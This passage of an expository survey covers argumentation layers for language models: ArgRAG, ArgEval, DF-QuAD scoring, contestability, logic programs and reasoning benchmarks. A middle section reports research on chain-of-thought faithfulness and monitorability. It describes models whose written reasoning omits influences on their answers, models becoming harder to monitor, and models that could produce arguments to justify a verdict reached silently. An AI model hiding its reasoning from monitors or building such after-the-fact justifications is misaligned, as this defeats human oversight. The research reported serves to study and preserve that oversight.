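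Their example is the claim that coffee improves cognitive performance. Of five passages, two support it, one contradicts it, and two are about other health effects. After the calculation, the supporting passages have strengths of 0.52 and 0.61, the contradicting one 0.39, and the claim 0.67. If a user who knows the underlying studies changes the base score of the first supporting passage to 0.1 and the contradicting passage to 0.9, the claim's strength drops to 0.46 and the program rejects it.

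Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on health claims, with passages from Wikipedia, and on claims by US presidential candidates, with passages from Reddit discussions. With GPT-4.1 mini and ten passages per claim, the results were:

| Method | Health claims | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.838 | 0.725 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.670 | 0.716 |
| ArgRAG | 0.898 | 0.804 |

These are the best results for argumentation with a language model. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, ArgRAG also beat every other method tested, though its lead over using no documents was only one or two points on the health claims. Ordinary retrieval often made results worse, probably because misleading or irrelevant passages affected the model's answers.

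If the model labels every passage irrelevant, ArgRAG discards them all and uses the model's direct answer, and this simpler feature may account for part of the advantage. A fair test of the argumentation itself would give ordinary retrieval the same fallback. One baseline included an instruction to ignore irrelevant passages, but it did no better than ordinary retrieval on the health claims.

Double counting is a particular danger here. If two Reddit posts repeat the same rumour, the model may label them as supporting each other, and each post then strengthens the other as well as the claim.

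### Writing the arguments once

If a model writes new arguments for every question, people have to check them every time. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) have the model write general arguments in advance and reuse them. Their system, ArgEval, advises on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines, lists the treatments, and writes arguments for and against each one, stating when each argument applies. One argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour affects a critical brain structure or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of general fitness.

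For each new patient, the model only extracts the relevant facts from the description. The program then removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met and computes the strength of each treatment with DF-QuAD. This approach again relies on a fixed list of concepts, such as the fitness score, but the model drafts the list and people can check it before anyone uses the system.

The test used 360 invented patients and nine treatments, with labels from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. With Qwen3-30B, the best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of the labels, compared with 86.3% for direct prompting, and the model wrote about a quarter as much text. With gpt-oss-20b, direct prompting did better, matching 87.8% compared with 84.9% for ArgEval. Results ranged from 44% to 88% across versions of ArgEval, because a flaw in the general arguments affects every patient.

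These percentages are hard to interpret because the accepted ranges overlap. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended", and 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". A useless system that gave every treatment 0.5 could therefore match every label. A separate measure of how well the scores ranked the treatments is more informative and shows the same split. With Qwen3-30B, the best version scored 0.977 and direct prompting scored 0.953, but with gpt-oss-20b, the best version scored 0.942 and direct prompting scored 0.958.

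Having the model score each treatment in advance made ArgEval worse, although scoring the claim in advance had helped argumentative LLMs. Dejl and colleagues suggest that this is because a treatment can be good in general but wrong for a particular patient, which would mean that advance scores help only when they are about the specific case.

### Filling in what people leave out

People rarely state all their premises. "Mary says that smoking causes cancer, so we should believe it" makes sense if Mary is a doctor, but the speaker leaves that premise out. A program that treats the argument as a single block of text has no premise to attack.

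Panisson and Trajano use *argument schemes* to restore the missing parts in *Towards Neurosymbolic Argumentative Agents*. A scheme is a common pattern of argument with slots to fill and a set of critical questions. The scheme for Mary's case has four premises: a person has a certain role, people in that role know about a subject, the person asserts something, and the assertion is about that subject. The language model recognises the scheme, fills in the slots, and supplies the unstated premises that Mary is a doctor and that doctors know about cancer. This produces a structured argument that a symbolic program can use.

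The critical questions include whether Mary has that role and whether she is reliable. In Panisson and Trajano's design, an agent accepts the argument only if its own knowledge supports every premise and answers every critical question positively. An objection can therefore target a specific premise or critical question, whereas the free-text arguments in the other systems lack such specific targets.

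A language model's guesses about missing premises need checking. If Mary makes a claim about cancer, general knowledge can suggest that doctors know about cancer, but not that Mary is a doctor. She might be a lawyer repeating something she read. The program should therefore record a restored premise as a hypothesis until something else confirms it, and not as a fact the speaker stated. Panisson and Trajano report that language models can reconstruct arguments well even when half of the parts are missing, but a reconstruction can match what the speaker probably meant and still contain a false premise.

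## What can a person check in such a system?

A program can calculate its verdict without any mistake from an argument with a false premise, so someone who checks only the calculation will miss the error. People who call argumentative systems checkable may have any of four questions in mind:

- Does the verdict follow from the displayed arguments and scores?
- Do those arguments and scores reflect what the neural module computed?
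- Are the premises true?
- Is an important argument missing?

Suppose a system advises whether to prescribe amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, for a sore throat. The claim "prescribe it" starts with a strength of 0.5. The system displays one supporting argument, "the patient has a high fever, so the infection is bacterial" (strength 0.8), and one attacking argument, "antibiotics have upset this patient's stomach before" (strength 0.2). DF-QuAD gives the claim a final strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.80, and the system recommends the drug because this is above its threshold of 0.5.

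The calculation is correct, but the rest of the argument has faults. The displayed argument doesn't mention that the language model chose 0.8 mainly because the referral letter said a senior consultant suspected bacteria. The letter gave somebody else's temperature, and the patient has no fever. The patient is also allergic to penicillin.

| Question | Answer in the example | What a person needs to check it |
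|---|---|---|
| Does the verdict follow? | Yes | The arguments, scores and formula |
| Do the scores reflect what the model computed? | No, the consultant's opinion is hidden | Experiments on the model |
| Are the premises true? | No, there is no fever | A thermometer |
| Is an argument missing? | Yes, the allergy | The patient's full record |

### Why the calculation is always open

An argumentative LLM computes its verdict with a formula whose only inputs are the arguments, the attacks and supports between them, and their base scores, so a person could repeat the calculation by hand. Freedman and colleagues call the system's explanation faithful "by construction" because it consists of the same inputs the program used to compute the verdict.

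A written chain of thought has no such guarantee. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes how a model first generates reasoning c from a question x, and then generates an answer from both x and c. Because the second step also uses x, something in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. DF-QuAD never receives x, so the consultant's opinion can affect the verdict only by changing an argument or a score.

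Some methods use formal argumentation to calculate the answer, while others use it to select information for a language model, which then gives the answer (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026, *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*). The paper's own method, Qlt-Arg, is of the second kind and treats each retrieved passage as an argument. When two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. The program computes the grounded set and gives the language model all the passages, their credibility scores and a list of those in the set. The model's answer need not follow the list, so the list is not guaranteed to explain the answer.

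Even when a formula calculates the answer, the claim's base score can outweigh the arguments, as in some argumentative LLMs. In Qnt-Arg, another method by Han and colleagues, that score can come from a separate model. Suppose the base score is 0.9, the combined support is 0.5 and the combined attack is 0.7. The claim's strength is then 0.9 − 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.72, so the system accepts the claim even though the attack is stronger than the support. A person can see that the base score decided the result, but the system gives no argument for that score.

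### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer by introducing an influence themselves. In the version described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a model answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor prefers a different option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Dejl and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, as evidence that written reasoning can omit factors that affect the output.

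*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* criticizes the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also argues that searching the text for a mention can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that didn't influence its reasoning. Its experiments used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Other researchers change a model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a mistake in a supposedly necessary step doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. The paper also reviews a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such reasoning, although the researchers tried only one kind of hint. According to *Lie to Me*,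 translating a model's reasoning into symbols avoids the problem for structured tasks, but not for open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate.

Developers also use written reasoning to watch for harmful behaviour, often by having a second model read it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines *monitorability* as how well monitors can catch a system behaving harmfully. This differs from faithfulness because a model can write only accurate steps and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out the factor that matters.

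Evidence on monitorability became less reassuring during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over their written reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide things there. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined this control and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Models whose initial training made them better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning could increase their control over what they wrote. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

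AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

Developers may be able to slow or reverse a loss of monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The training improved monitorability in all three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor.

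These trends matter for argument layers too, because a model that can reach a verdict without writing anything could then produce arguments and scores to match it. The explanation would still be faithful by construction to every step after the scores.

### Do the scores reflect the arguments?

A person can partly check a score by rewording the argument. If "the patient has a high fever" gets 0.8 and "the patient's temperature is well above normal" gets 0.6, the score depends on something other than the content. Freedman and colleagues measured this variation on 150 sets of paraphrases. For an untrained Qwen3-8B, the average variance within a set was 0.013, or a typical spread of about 0.11 around the mean. Their trained score models reduced the variance to between 0.005 and 0.008, or a spread of about 0.07 to 0.09. In the penguin example, an error of less than 0.04 in one score could change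 the verdict, so wording alone could still determine the verdict in a close case.

Consistency is not enough, since a model that gave every argument 0.5 would be perfectly consistent. A person who suspected a particular influence on a score could test for it. In the amoxicillin example, they could delete the consultant's opinion from the letter and ask for the score again. If the score fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the displayed argument was not the main reason for the original score. But the person would first have to guess what the hidden influence might be.

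### Finding arguments inside a network

A different approach is to look for arguments in the network itself. Potyka's correspondence turns every unit of certain networks into an argument. The result is exact but far too large to read. Rago's *A Little of That Human Touch* describes methods that produce smaller results. In deep argumentative explanation (DAX), researchers pick units or groups of units as possible arguments and treat a quantity from the network, such as an activation, as an argument's strength. Gradual argumentation normally computes strengths from known attacks and supports. DAX reverses this by labelling a connection as an attack or a support according to how the strengths behave.

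One of Rago's examples is a network that classifies texts by topic. Part of the network, called a filter, responds, roughly, to military terms. In the diagram, certain words in the text support the filter, and the filter attacks the classification "Business". A reader can select the filter to see which words activated it.

However, the label "military terms" could be wrong. If the filter also responds to words such as "defence" and "attack" in football reports, the diagram may correctly show that the filter counted against "Business" but give the wrong reason.

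SpArX, which Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni published in 2023, first makes the neural network sparser and then translates it into arguments. The sparser network gives a diagram that is easier to read, but it may no longer behave like the original. Rago defines faithfulness as how closely an explanation aligns with the model, and reports that SpArX was more faithful than the methods its designers compared it with.

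Researchers can measure faithfulness by giving the original and merged networks the same inputs and comparing their outputs. Suppose two hidden units have activations of 0.8 and 0.6 and feed a logistic output unit with weights of 2 and 1. The weighted sum is 2.2 and the output is 0.90. Merging the units into one with their average activation, 0.7, and their total weight, 3, gives a sum of 2.1 and nearly the same output, 0.89. But on an input where the activations are 0.9 and 0.1, the original output is 0.87 and the merged one is 0.82. The merged network is a good explanation only for inputs on which the two units behave alike, so the measured faithfulness depends on which inputs the researchers test.

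A stricter test also compares the hidden units, because two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways. Rago similarly distinguishes explanations that use only a model's inputs and outputs from *mechanistic* ones, which consider its internal workings.

As of 2024, Rago knew of no such translation for transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A person also cannot correct the network by editing an extracted framework. Someone who thinks military terms should not count against "Business" can delete that arrow from the diagram, but the network will still classify texts as before.

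### Sources and missing arguments

Checking whether a premise is true requires evidence from outside the framework. Freedman and colleagues' trained system provides none, while ArgRAG at least shows the passages it used. ArgEval records which passages of the clinical guidelines mention each treatment, so a doctor can look them up. But it doesn't link passages to individual arguments, so the doctor still has to find the sentence relevant to each argument.

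ArgEval also makes it fairly easy to check whether a recommendation depends on something it should not. Dejl and colleagues included each patient's sex in the descriptions, although it should not affect the choice of treatment. Because the language model only extracts facts about a new patient, sex can affect a recommendation only if an argument's condition refers to it or if mentioning it causes errors in the extraction. A person can rule out the first possibility by reading the conditions. With a model that answers directly, they would have to change the sex in many descriptions and see whether the answers changed.

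A missing argument is harder to notice than a false one because it isn't there to read. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect omissions when a complete source exists. The method turns a debate and its summary into two argumentation frameworks and compares each proposal's strength in them. In the paper's example, a debate contains six arguments about two proposals. One summary keeps four of the arguments but drops both direct attacks on the first proposal, so that proposal changes from opposed on balance to supported on balance. Another summary keeps only three arguments but preserves the balance on both proposals, which shows that the number of arguments kept is a poor guide to whether a summary is fair.

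The comparison is only as accurate as the two frameworks, so an apparent omission may be a misclassified relation between two arguments. Experts on EU politics classified 481 pairs of arguments as attack, support or neither, and two experts agreed on 76.6% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the final labels for 74% of the pairs, and the cheaper model that Cunningham and colleagues used for the rest of the study did so for 68%.

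Nobody has a complete list of arguments about whether to give a particular patient amoxicillin, but a checklist can help with the most predictable gaps. For example, ArgEval can use an argument scheme, written with a medical expert, that covers whether the patient has any contraindications, whether guidelines show a net benefit, and whether a better alternative exists.

A checklist does not help if the program has an argument but wrongly leaves it out. In one of Dejl and colleagues' cases, ArgEval had correctly recorded when surgery is unsuitable. It failed to infer that this included a patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, so it ranked surgery too high. An interface that also shows the removed arguments, and the condition each one failed to meet, would give a doctor a chance to notice the error.

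Hiding weak arguments to make a diagram readable can cause a similar problem. Under DF-QuAD, ten attackers with a strength of 0.1 each have a combined strength of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. An interface that showed only arguments above 0.2 would hide all ten, and the reader could not reproduce the verdict from the screen.

### What an objection must change

Contestability is of little use unless people can predict how an objection will affect the decision. According to Rago, some jurisdictions require contestability by law, and the EU's data protection regulation includes a right to contest certain decisions. An ordinary language model may change its answer when a user says it is wrong, but nothing guarantees the direction of the change.

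In a framework with scores, the direction of an argument's effect on the claim depends on whether the argument reaches the claim through an even or odd number of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues call an argument *pro* if the number is even and *con* if it is odd. "Antibiotics have upset this patient's stomach before" attacks the claim directly, so it is con. If a doctor attacks that argument with "that was a different antibiotic", the new argument reaches the claim through two attacks and is pro.

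Under DF-QuAD, if each argument has only one route to the claim, raising a pro argument's score never weakens the claim, and raising a con argument's score never strengthens it. The change may have no effect, for example if another argument on the same side already has a strength of 1.

An argument that has two routes to the claim can be both pro and con. For example, "the patient is elderly" may support "an untreated infection would be dangerous", which supports the prescription, and also "side effects are likely", which attacks it. Raising the argument's score can then raise or lower the claim's score, depending on the other numbers. Argumentative LLMs and ArgEval avoid this because their frameworks are trees, in which every argument has exactly one route to the claim.

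Even when the direction of a change in strength is guaranteed, the verdict may stay the same. If the doctor adds the penicillin allergy as an attacker with a strength of 0.95, the combined attack becomes 1 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.96. The claim's strength falls from 0.80 to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.8) = 0.42, and the system stops recommending the drug. But if the fever argument had scored 0.98 instead of 0.8, the claim's strength would be 0.51, and the system would still recommend penicillin to an allergic patient.

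Giving the allergy a strength of 1 would keep the claim at or below 0.5, no matter how strong its support was. A priority like those in Bob's story would express the doctor's meaning more directly, because the doctor does not mean to weigh the allergy against the fever. A system that lets people change scores but not priorities therefore limits the objections they can make.

### Corrections that reach other patients

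When a system writes new arguments for every case, a correction helps only in the case where it is made. Dejl and colleagues call this *local* contestability. They call a method *globally* contestable if a correction made in one case can improve the method's results in others. In ArgEval, a change to a general argument applies to every patient who meets that argument's conditions.

Dejl and colleagues tested the idea on one patient, using a version of ArgEval with moderate accuracy. ArgEval correctly recommended a 40 Gy course of radiotherapy (Gy, or gray, is a unit of radiation dose), but it ranked a 60 Gy course and surgery above temozolomide, a chemotherapy drug that would have been suitable. The framework for the 60 Gy course had four supporting arguments and two attacking ones. The attacking arguments were correct that elderly patients usually do better with 40 Gy, but the supporting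 arguments outweighed them. The researchers slightly raised the base scores of the attacking arguments and lowered those of the supporting ones, which brought the score for the 60 Gy course just below 0.5. For surgery, they clarified the descriptions of two facts that the language model had to extract, and it then identified a tumour in the thalamus as a reason against operating.

Across all 360 patients, the share of matching labels rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, a net gain of about 250 labels out of 3,240. The treatment rankings also improved, from 0.965 to 0.978 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The corrected version had the highest scores of any method tested with the same language model, although it beat direct prompting by only about three matching labels.

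The test patients were unusually well suited to this kind of repair. Dejl and colleagues generated them from every combination of a few facts, whereas real patients differ in more ways. A third of the test patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so one repair could help many of them. The accepted range for "not recommended" also ends at 0.5, so a repair that moves a score from just above 0.5 to just below it can turn a mismatch into a match without changing the advice much.

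A bad correction would spread as widely as a good one. The definition of global contestability requires only that a correction *can* improve other cases. A doctor who lowered the scores for surgery after one poor outcome might worsen the advice for every patient who needed surgery. Before accepting a correction, a hospital could run the old and new versions on past patients' data and have a specialist review each recommendation that changed. Running this comparison takes little computation in ArgEval, because once the program has extracted the facts about past patients, it only has to recalculate the recommendations when a score changes.

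### What user studies have measured

The researchers made those corrections themselves, knowing fully how the system worked. Dejl and colleagues leave user studies to future work. Freedman and colleagues do the same for their trained system, and suggest testing whether people agree with its scores and whether its explanations help them make decisions.

Rago and colleagues gave users of a film recommender argumentative explanations as text, as a table or as a conversation. They reported in 2021 that people understood and trusted the recommender more after any of the three. People's preferences varied widely, so designers may need to offer several formats. Even so, Rago says that user studies of explanation methods are generally lacking, and argues that researchers need them to confirm the claimed advantages of argumentation.

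Greater trust in a system is weak evidence that people can check it, because irrelevant explanations also raised reported trust in the Eurovision experiment. The COGNICA study measured greater agreement with the program, which is not much better evidence.

A more direct test would give doctors recommendations with planted errors. The errors would be false premises, omissions of important arguments, and scores that depended on something the argument did not mention. One group would see the framework, a second would see a written chain of thought, and a third would see only the recommendation. The researchers would measure how many errors each group found, how often it rejected correct advice, and how long it took. They could also ask the first group to correct the framework, then test whether the corrections improved advice for patients the doctors had not seen.

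## Is a formal argument layer needed when neural models can already reason?

The most serious objection to building an argument layer is that neural networks can now do the deliberate reasoning themselves.

In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, in every dimension. It was one of three discoveries OpenAI announced on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Earlier that month, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model, and counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according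 to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

Neural models can find proofs without a separate symbolic module. An earlier result in geometry came from a general-purpose reasoning model. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* notes that nobody had trained this model specifically for mathematics or added software to search through proof strategies. A forum post by a user of the proof checker Lean, kept in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, similarly reports that OpenAI's model for the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad used no tools, not even Lean.

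### How training produces slow reasoning

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A reasoning model uses this to work through a problem in text before it answers. It can write down a guess, follow it to a contradiction and try something else, so the text works like working memory. Each token is a fast neural prediction, but thousands of them make a slow process that can explore a supposition without accepting it. Evans and Stanovich treat that ability as the defining feature of deliberate thought, and providing it was one of the main reasons for adding an argument layer.

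In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) attribute recent progress partly to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer. In the version they use, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and earn 1 point each. The average is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Over many problems, habits that lead to right answers, such as rechecking a step, become more common without anyone writing them down as rules. If all eight attempts fail, the model has no difference in scores to learn from.

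Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, propose that people think through neural activity and use symbols mainly to communicate, including with themselves. Part of their evidence is that a concept evokes very similar brain activity whether a person reads the English word, reads the Portuguese word or sees a picture. But on this theory people also need symbols to justify their conclusions. A system could therefore reason well without an argument layer and still need one to give reasons that others can dispute, although reasons added afterwards may not reflect how the system reached its conclusion.

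### Why the proof went into Lean

OpenAI's model found the local smoothing proof on 18 October, and a Lean version existed the next day. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. People then don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof.

The checker did not do the creative work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier set of results, reports that the model found the arguments first and put them into Lean afterwards. But checking was useful because long arguments in ordinary language often contain mistakes. Within days of the 6 October release, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Human proofs contain mistakes too. Quanta Magazine reports that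 the start-up Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers when it formalised one of the longest proofs in mathematics.

Formal checking has limits too. Leech and colleagues found that only 42% of the 6 October results came with a complete Lean certificate, and as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Lean can certify only the statement it receives, and an argument layer is similarly limited to the percepts it receives. A formal proof may also explain very little. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a blog post, complains that the Lean proof of one OpenAI result gives the post's author no understanding.

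The episode therefore suggests a smaller role for an explicit layer than Dietz and colleagues had in mind. A neural model could do the reasoning, and a simple program with agreed rules could check the result.

### What strict proof leaves out

Lean can check a proof without looking at anything else because, in classical logic, no new fact can undo a conclusion that follows from its premises. When a conclusion rests on a rule with exceptions, such as "birds usually fly", a new fact can undo it, so a program checking the conclusion has to look for arguments against it.

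Lean could still be useful here, because Dung's definitions are ordinary mathematics. In the bird example, it could verify that {W, P} is acceptable and that no acceptable set supports "flies". But the proof would apply only to that framework. A report that the bird is over a metre tall would create a new framework with a different answer. The proof also would not show that the penguin rule should have priority over the bird rule.

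Conflicting evidence causes a different problem, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. If one alibi witness places the suspect in Leeds and the other in York, a program that accepts both claims, along with the fact that nobody can be in two places at once, could prove anything, including that the suspect is guilty. Argumentation keeps the witnesses' claims in separate acceptable sets and can still conclude that the suspect is innocent.

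People may also disagree about values, and then they may have no shared premises to start from. Argumentation can separate the conclusions that depend on a value judgement from those that don't, as in the insulin example. It can't determine which ranking of values is right, and it doesn't guarantee that the premises are true or that someone has thought of every relevant argument.

### Can language models handle exceptions themselves?

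A language model might not need a program to work out which arguments stand. Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,440 problems with rules, exceptions and priorities. Each task required the model either to work out which claims stand or to change the rules or facts so that a particular claim would stand or fall. An argumentation program generated and scored the problems. A second, independently written program agreed with it about which claims stand in all 11,400 sets of rules and facts they compared.

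The table shows how often some of the models, each at its best setting, got a whole problem right. Problems at higher levels have longer chains of reasoning and more interacting arguments.

| Model | All problems | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 76.7% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
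| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3% | 58.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0% | 45.2% | 16.0% |

Many wrong answers were nearly right. On a task that required finding the status of several claims under the grounded method, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 89.7 out of 100 for partial correctness but got the whole answer right only 34.2% of the time. Qwen3.5 27B scored 88.7 for partial correctness and got the whole answer right 35.8% of the time. A nearly right answer can still be dangerous if the one mistake concerns the patient's allergy. Once the framework exists, an ordinary program can compute the grounded set exactly and quickly, so there is little reason to have a language model do it.

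Newer models may close the gap. The test included no Claude models and none of OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, and more reasoning usually helped. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score rose from 61.5% at low effort to 82.4% at high effort. Even so, it completed only 57.5% of the problems that required identifying why a claim fails and which arguments defeat it. A person needs this information to contest a decision.

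Deveci and colleagues also used the argumentation program to supply the rewards for training. After training, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, solved 53.3% of a separate set of problems, up from 20.4%. Most of the gain came from tasks that involve changing the rules or facts, where success rose from 24.4% to 80.0%, compared with a rise from 16.4% to 26.6% on tasks that involve analysing a given set of rules and facts. On one type of problem, the model earned a reward in only 1 of 2,480 training attempts, and after training it never solved that type in the tests.

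The training carried over only partly to other tests. Scores rose by one or two points on three benchmarks of reasoning with exceptions but did not change on Belief-R, which tests whether a model withdraws a conclusion when new evidence calls for it. The model almost never did, before or after training. Formal argumentation can help train a reasoning model without being part of the finished system, but this experiment covered only one small model and one training run.

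In two other benchmarks, a model makes proposals and a program checks them. In *DeFAb* (2026), the model proposes a change to a set of rules with exceptions, and the program checks whether the change works and whether it removes conclusions that should have been kept. In *ABD* (2026), the model writes a rule for exceptions, and a solver computes how few exceptions would have been enough. *ABD* also cites a finding by Ren and colleagues that language models are much worse at computing complete solutions to logic programs than at checking proposed ones.

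### Logic programs give the same answers

An explicit layer for rules with exceptions does not have to use argumentation. Logic programs do the same job, and Proietti and Toni use Tweety to show how closely the two correspond. The program has two rules and two facts:

- flies(X) ← bird(X), not ¬flies(X)
- ¬flies(X) ← penguin(X)
- bird(tweety)
- penguin(tweety)

The arrow means "if", and X stands for any object. The word "not" means that the program cannot derive what follows it, and "¬flies" is just a name for "does not fly". The first rule means that a bird flies unless the program can derive that it does not fly.

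To test whether a set of statements is a *stable model*, one deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the set contradicts, drops the remaining "not" conditions, and derives everything that follows. The set is stable if the result is the same set. For example, the set in which Tweety is a bird, is a penguin and does not fly contradicts "not ¬flies(tweety)", so the first rule is deleted. The second rule and the two facts then yield the same three statements, so the set is stable. If the set contains "flies" instead of "¬flies", the first rule stays and the program derives both "flies" and "¬flies", so the set is not stable.

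Treating every "not" statement as an assumption turns the program into assumption-based argumentation. The penguin argument then attacks the assumption "not ¬flies(tweety)", and the only stable set supports the conclusion that Tweety does not fly. Proietti and Toni note that, for any program translated this way, the stable sets correspond exactly to the program's stable models.

The argumentative form therefore gives no new answers under stable semantics, but it makes the reasons easier to see. The stable model lists what is true of Tweety, while the arguments also show which assumption failed and what defeated it. A programmer could work this out from the rules, but a doctor or a judge may find the arguments easier to follow.

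Argumentation offers other ways of choosing a set of arguments to accept. Suppose someone adds three unrelated rules that form a ring in which each argument attacks the next. The whole program then has no stable model, so the answer about Tweety is lost, but the grounded and preferred sets would still support the conclusion that Tweety does not fly. Logic programming has counterparts to some of these methods, so part of the difference is presentation.

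Logic programs had a practical lead over argumentation systems in 2023. Proietti and Toni listed eight methods that combined logic programs with neural networks. One of these, pix2rule, learned to process images and learned rules at the same time, which no argumentation system they knew of could do. An engineer could run a logic-program solver and show its results to users as arguments.

### Probabilities instead of arguments

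DeepProbLog treats a network's outputs as the probabilities of facts in a logic program. Suppose the system knows that an animal is a bird and the network gives a probability of 0.3 that it is a penguin. Under the rules above, a bird flies unless it is a penguin, so the probability that it flies is 0.7. If the network is well calibrated and the rules are right, about 70% of such birds will fly, whereas a DF-QuAD strength of 0.7 doesn't correspond to any such frequency.

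DeepProbLog uses *stratified* programs, in which no statement depends on itself through a "not". The bird program is stratified, but the rules about Nixon are not, because they make him a pacifist unless the program can derive that he is not, and not a pacifist unless it can derive that he is. In a stratified program, each combination of facts gives exactly one answer, so the rules cannot create a dilemma. The designer would have to replace the conflict about Nixon with a probability, such as the share of Republican Quakers who are pacifists.

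Probability is the better choice when the uncertainty comes from a blurred photograph or when somebody can count similar cases. It helps much less with conflicts of value. A hospital can use data on past patients to estimate how often a treatment works, but that data can't determine how much weight a patient's wishes should have against the doctor's advice.

### Letting models argue freely

A designer could also keep the arguments but drop the formal rule for deciding which side wins. Several language models would argue in ordinary language, and another would judge. Nobody would have to define concepts or priorities, and the judge might notice when two arguments make the same point, which DF-QuAD cannot do. But people could not work out in advance how an objection would affect the verdict.

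Han and colleagues compared a formula with a language model judge on 2,186 questions about real debates, such as which side won or whether a reply changed someone's mind. They first removed any text that gave away the outcome. A language model wrote arguments from each speaker's point of view. In the Qnt-Arg method, the DF-QuAD formula combined these arguments. In two other versions, a language model read the same arguments and decided. The table also includes a *decision model*, which returns scores for fixed options instead of writing text.

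| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model, direct answer | 74.4% |
| Decision model, direct answer | 77.0% |
| Model judge, given the arguments | 73.9% |
| Model judge, also given their relations and scores | 75.1% |
| Formula (Qnt-Arg) | 78.4% |

The language model was slightly more accurate when it answered directly than when it read the arguments first. The formula did better, but it started from the decision model's answer, and its accuracy fell to 74.8% with a neutral starting point. The judge with relations and scores also had the decision model's answer, so the formula used the same information better than the judge did. The formula answered 31 more of the 2,186 questions correctly than the decision model alone.

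That advantage came entirely from uncertain cases. When the decision model's confidence was at least 0.8, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. A system could therefore skip the arguments when the decision model is confident, as SOFAI's controller skips its slow solver.

This experiment does not fully test free-form debate, in which models respond to one another over several rounds and can revise their answers. It also measured how well each method predicted the outcome of a debate, even though the side that persuades an audience may be wrong.

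### What the layer costs

Somebody has to write the layer's rules, though AI is making this kind of formalisation much faster. Quanta Magazine reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13 million lines of code. By November, the same job took 30 hours. Clinical guidelines are much shorter, but mistakes in translating them are harder to catch. The proof checker Lean rejects a proof with an invalid step, but an argumentation program will run a mistranslated guideline without warning, so a person who knows the guideline still has to check the rules.

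The rules also need maintenance. A layer with 200 rules has 19,900 pairs. Most pairs will never conflict, but someone has to check each new rule against all the others and set priorities between any that conflict. But a neural model's knowledge goes out of date too. If a hospital stops using a drug, an editor can change the relevant rule and see which recommendations change. With only a neural model, the hospital would have to retrain the model or add the new policy to its instructions, then test whether the model follows it.

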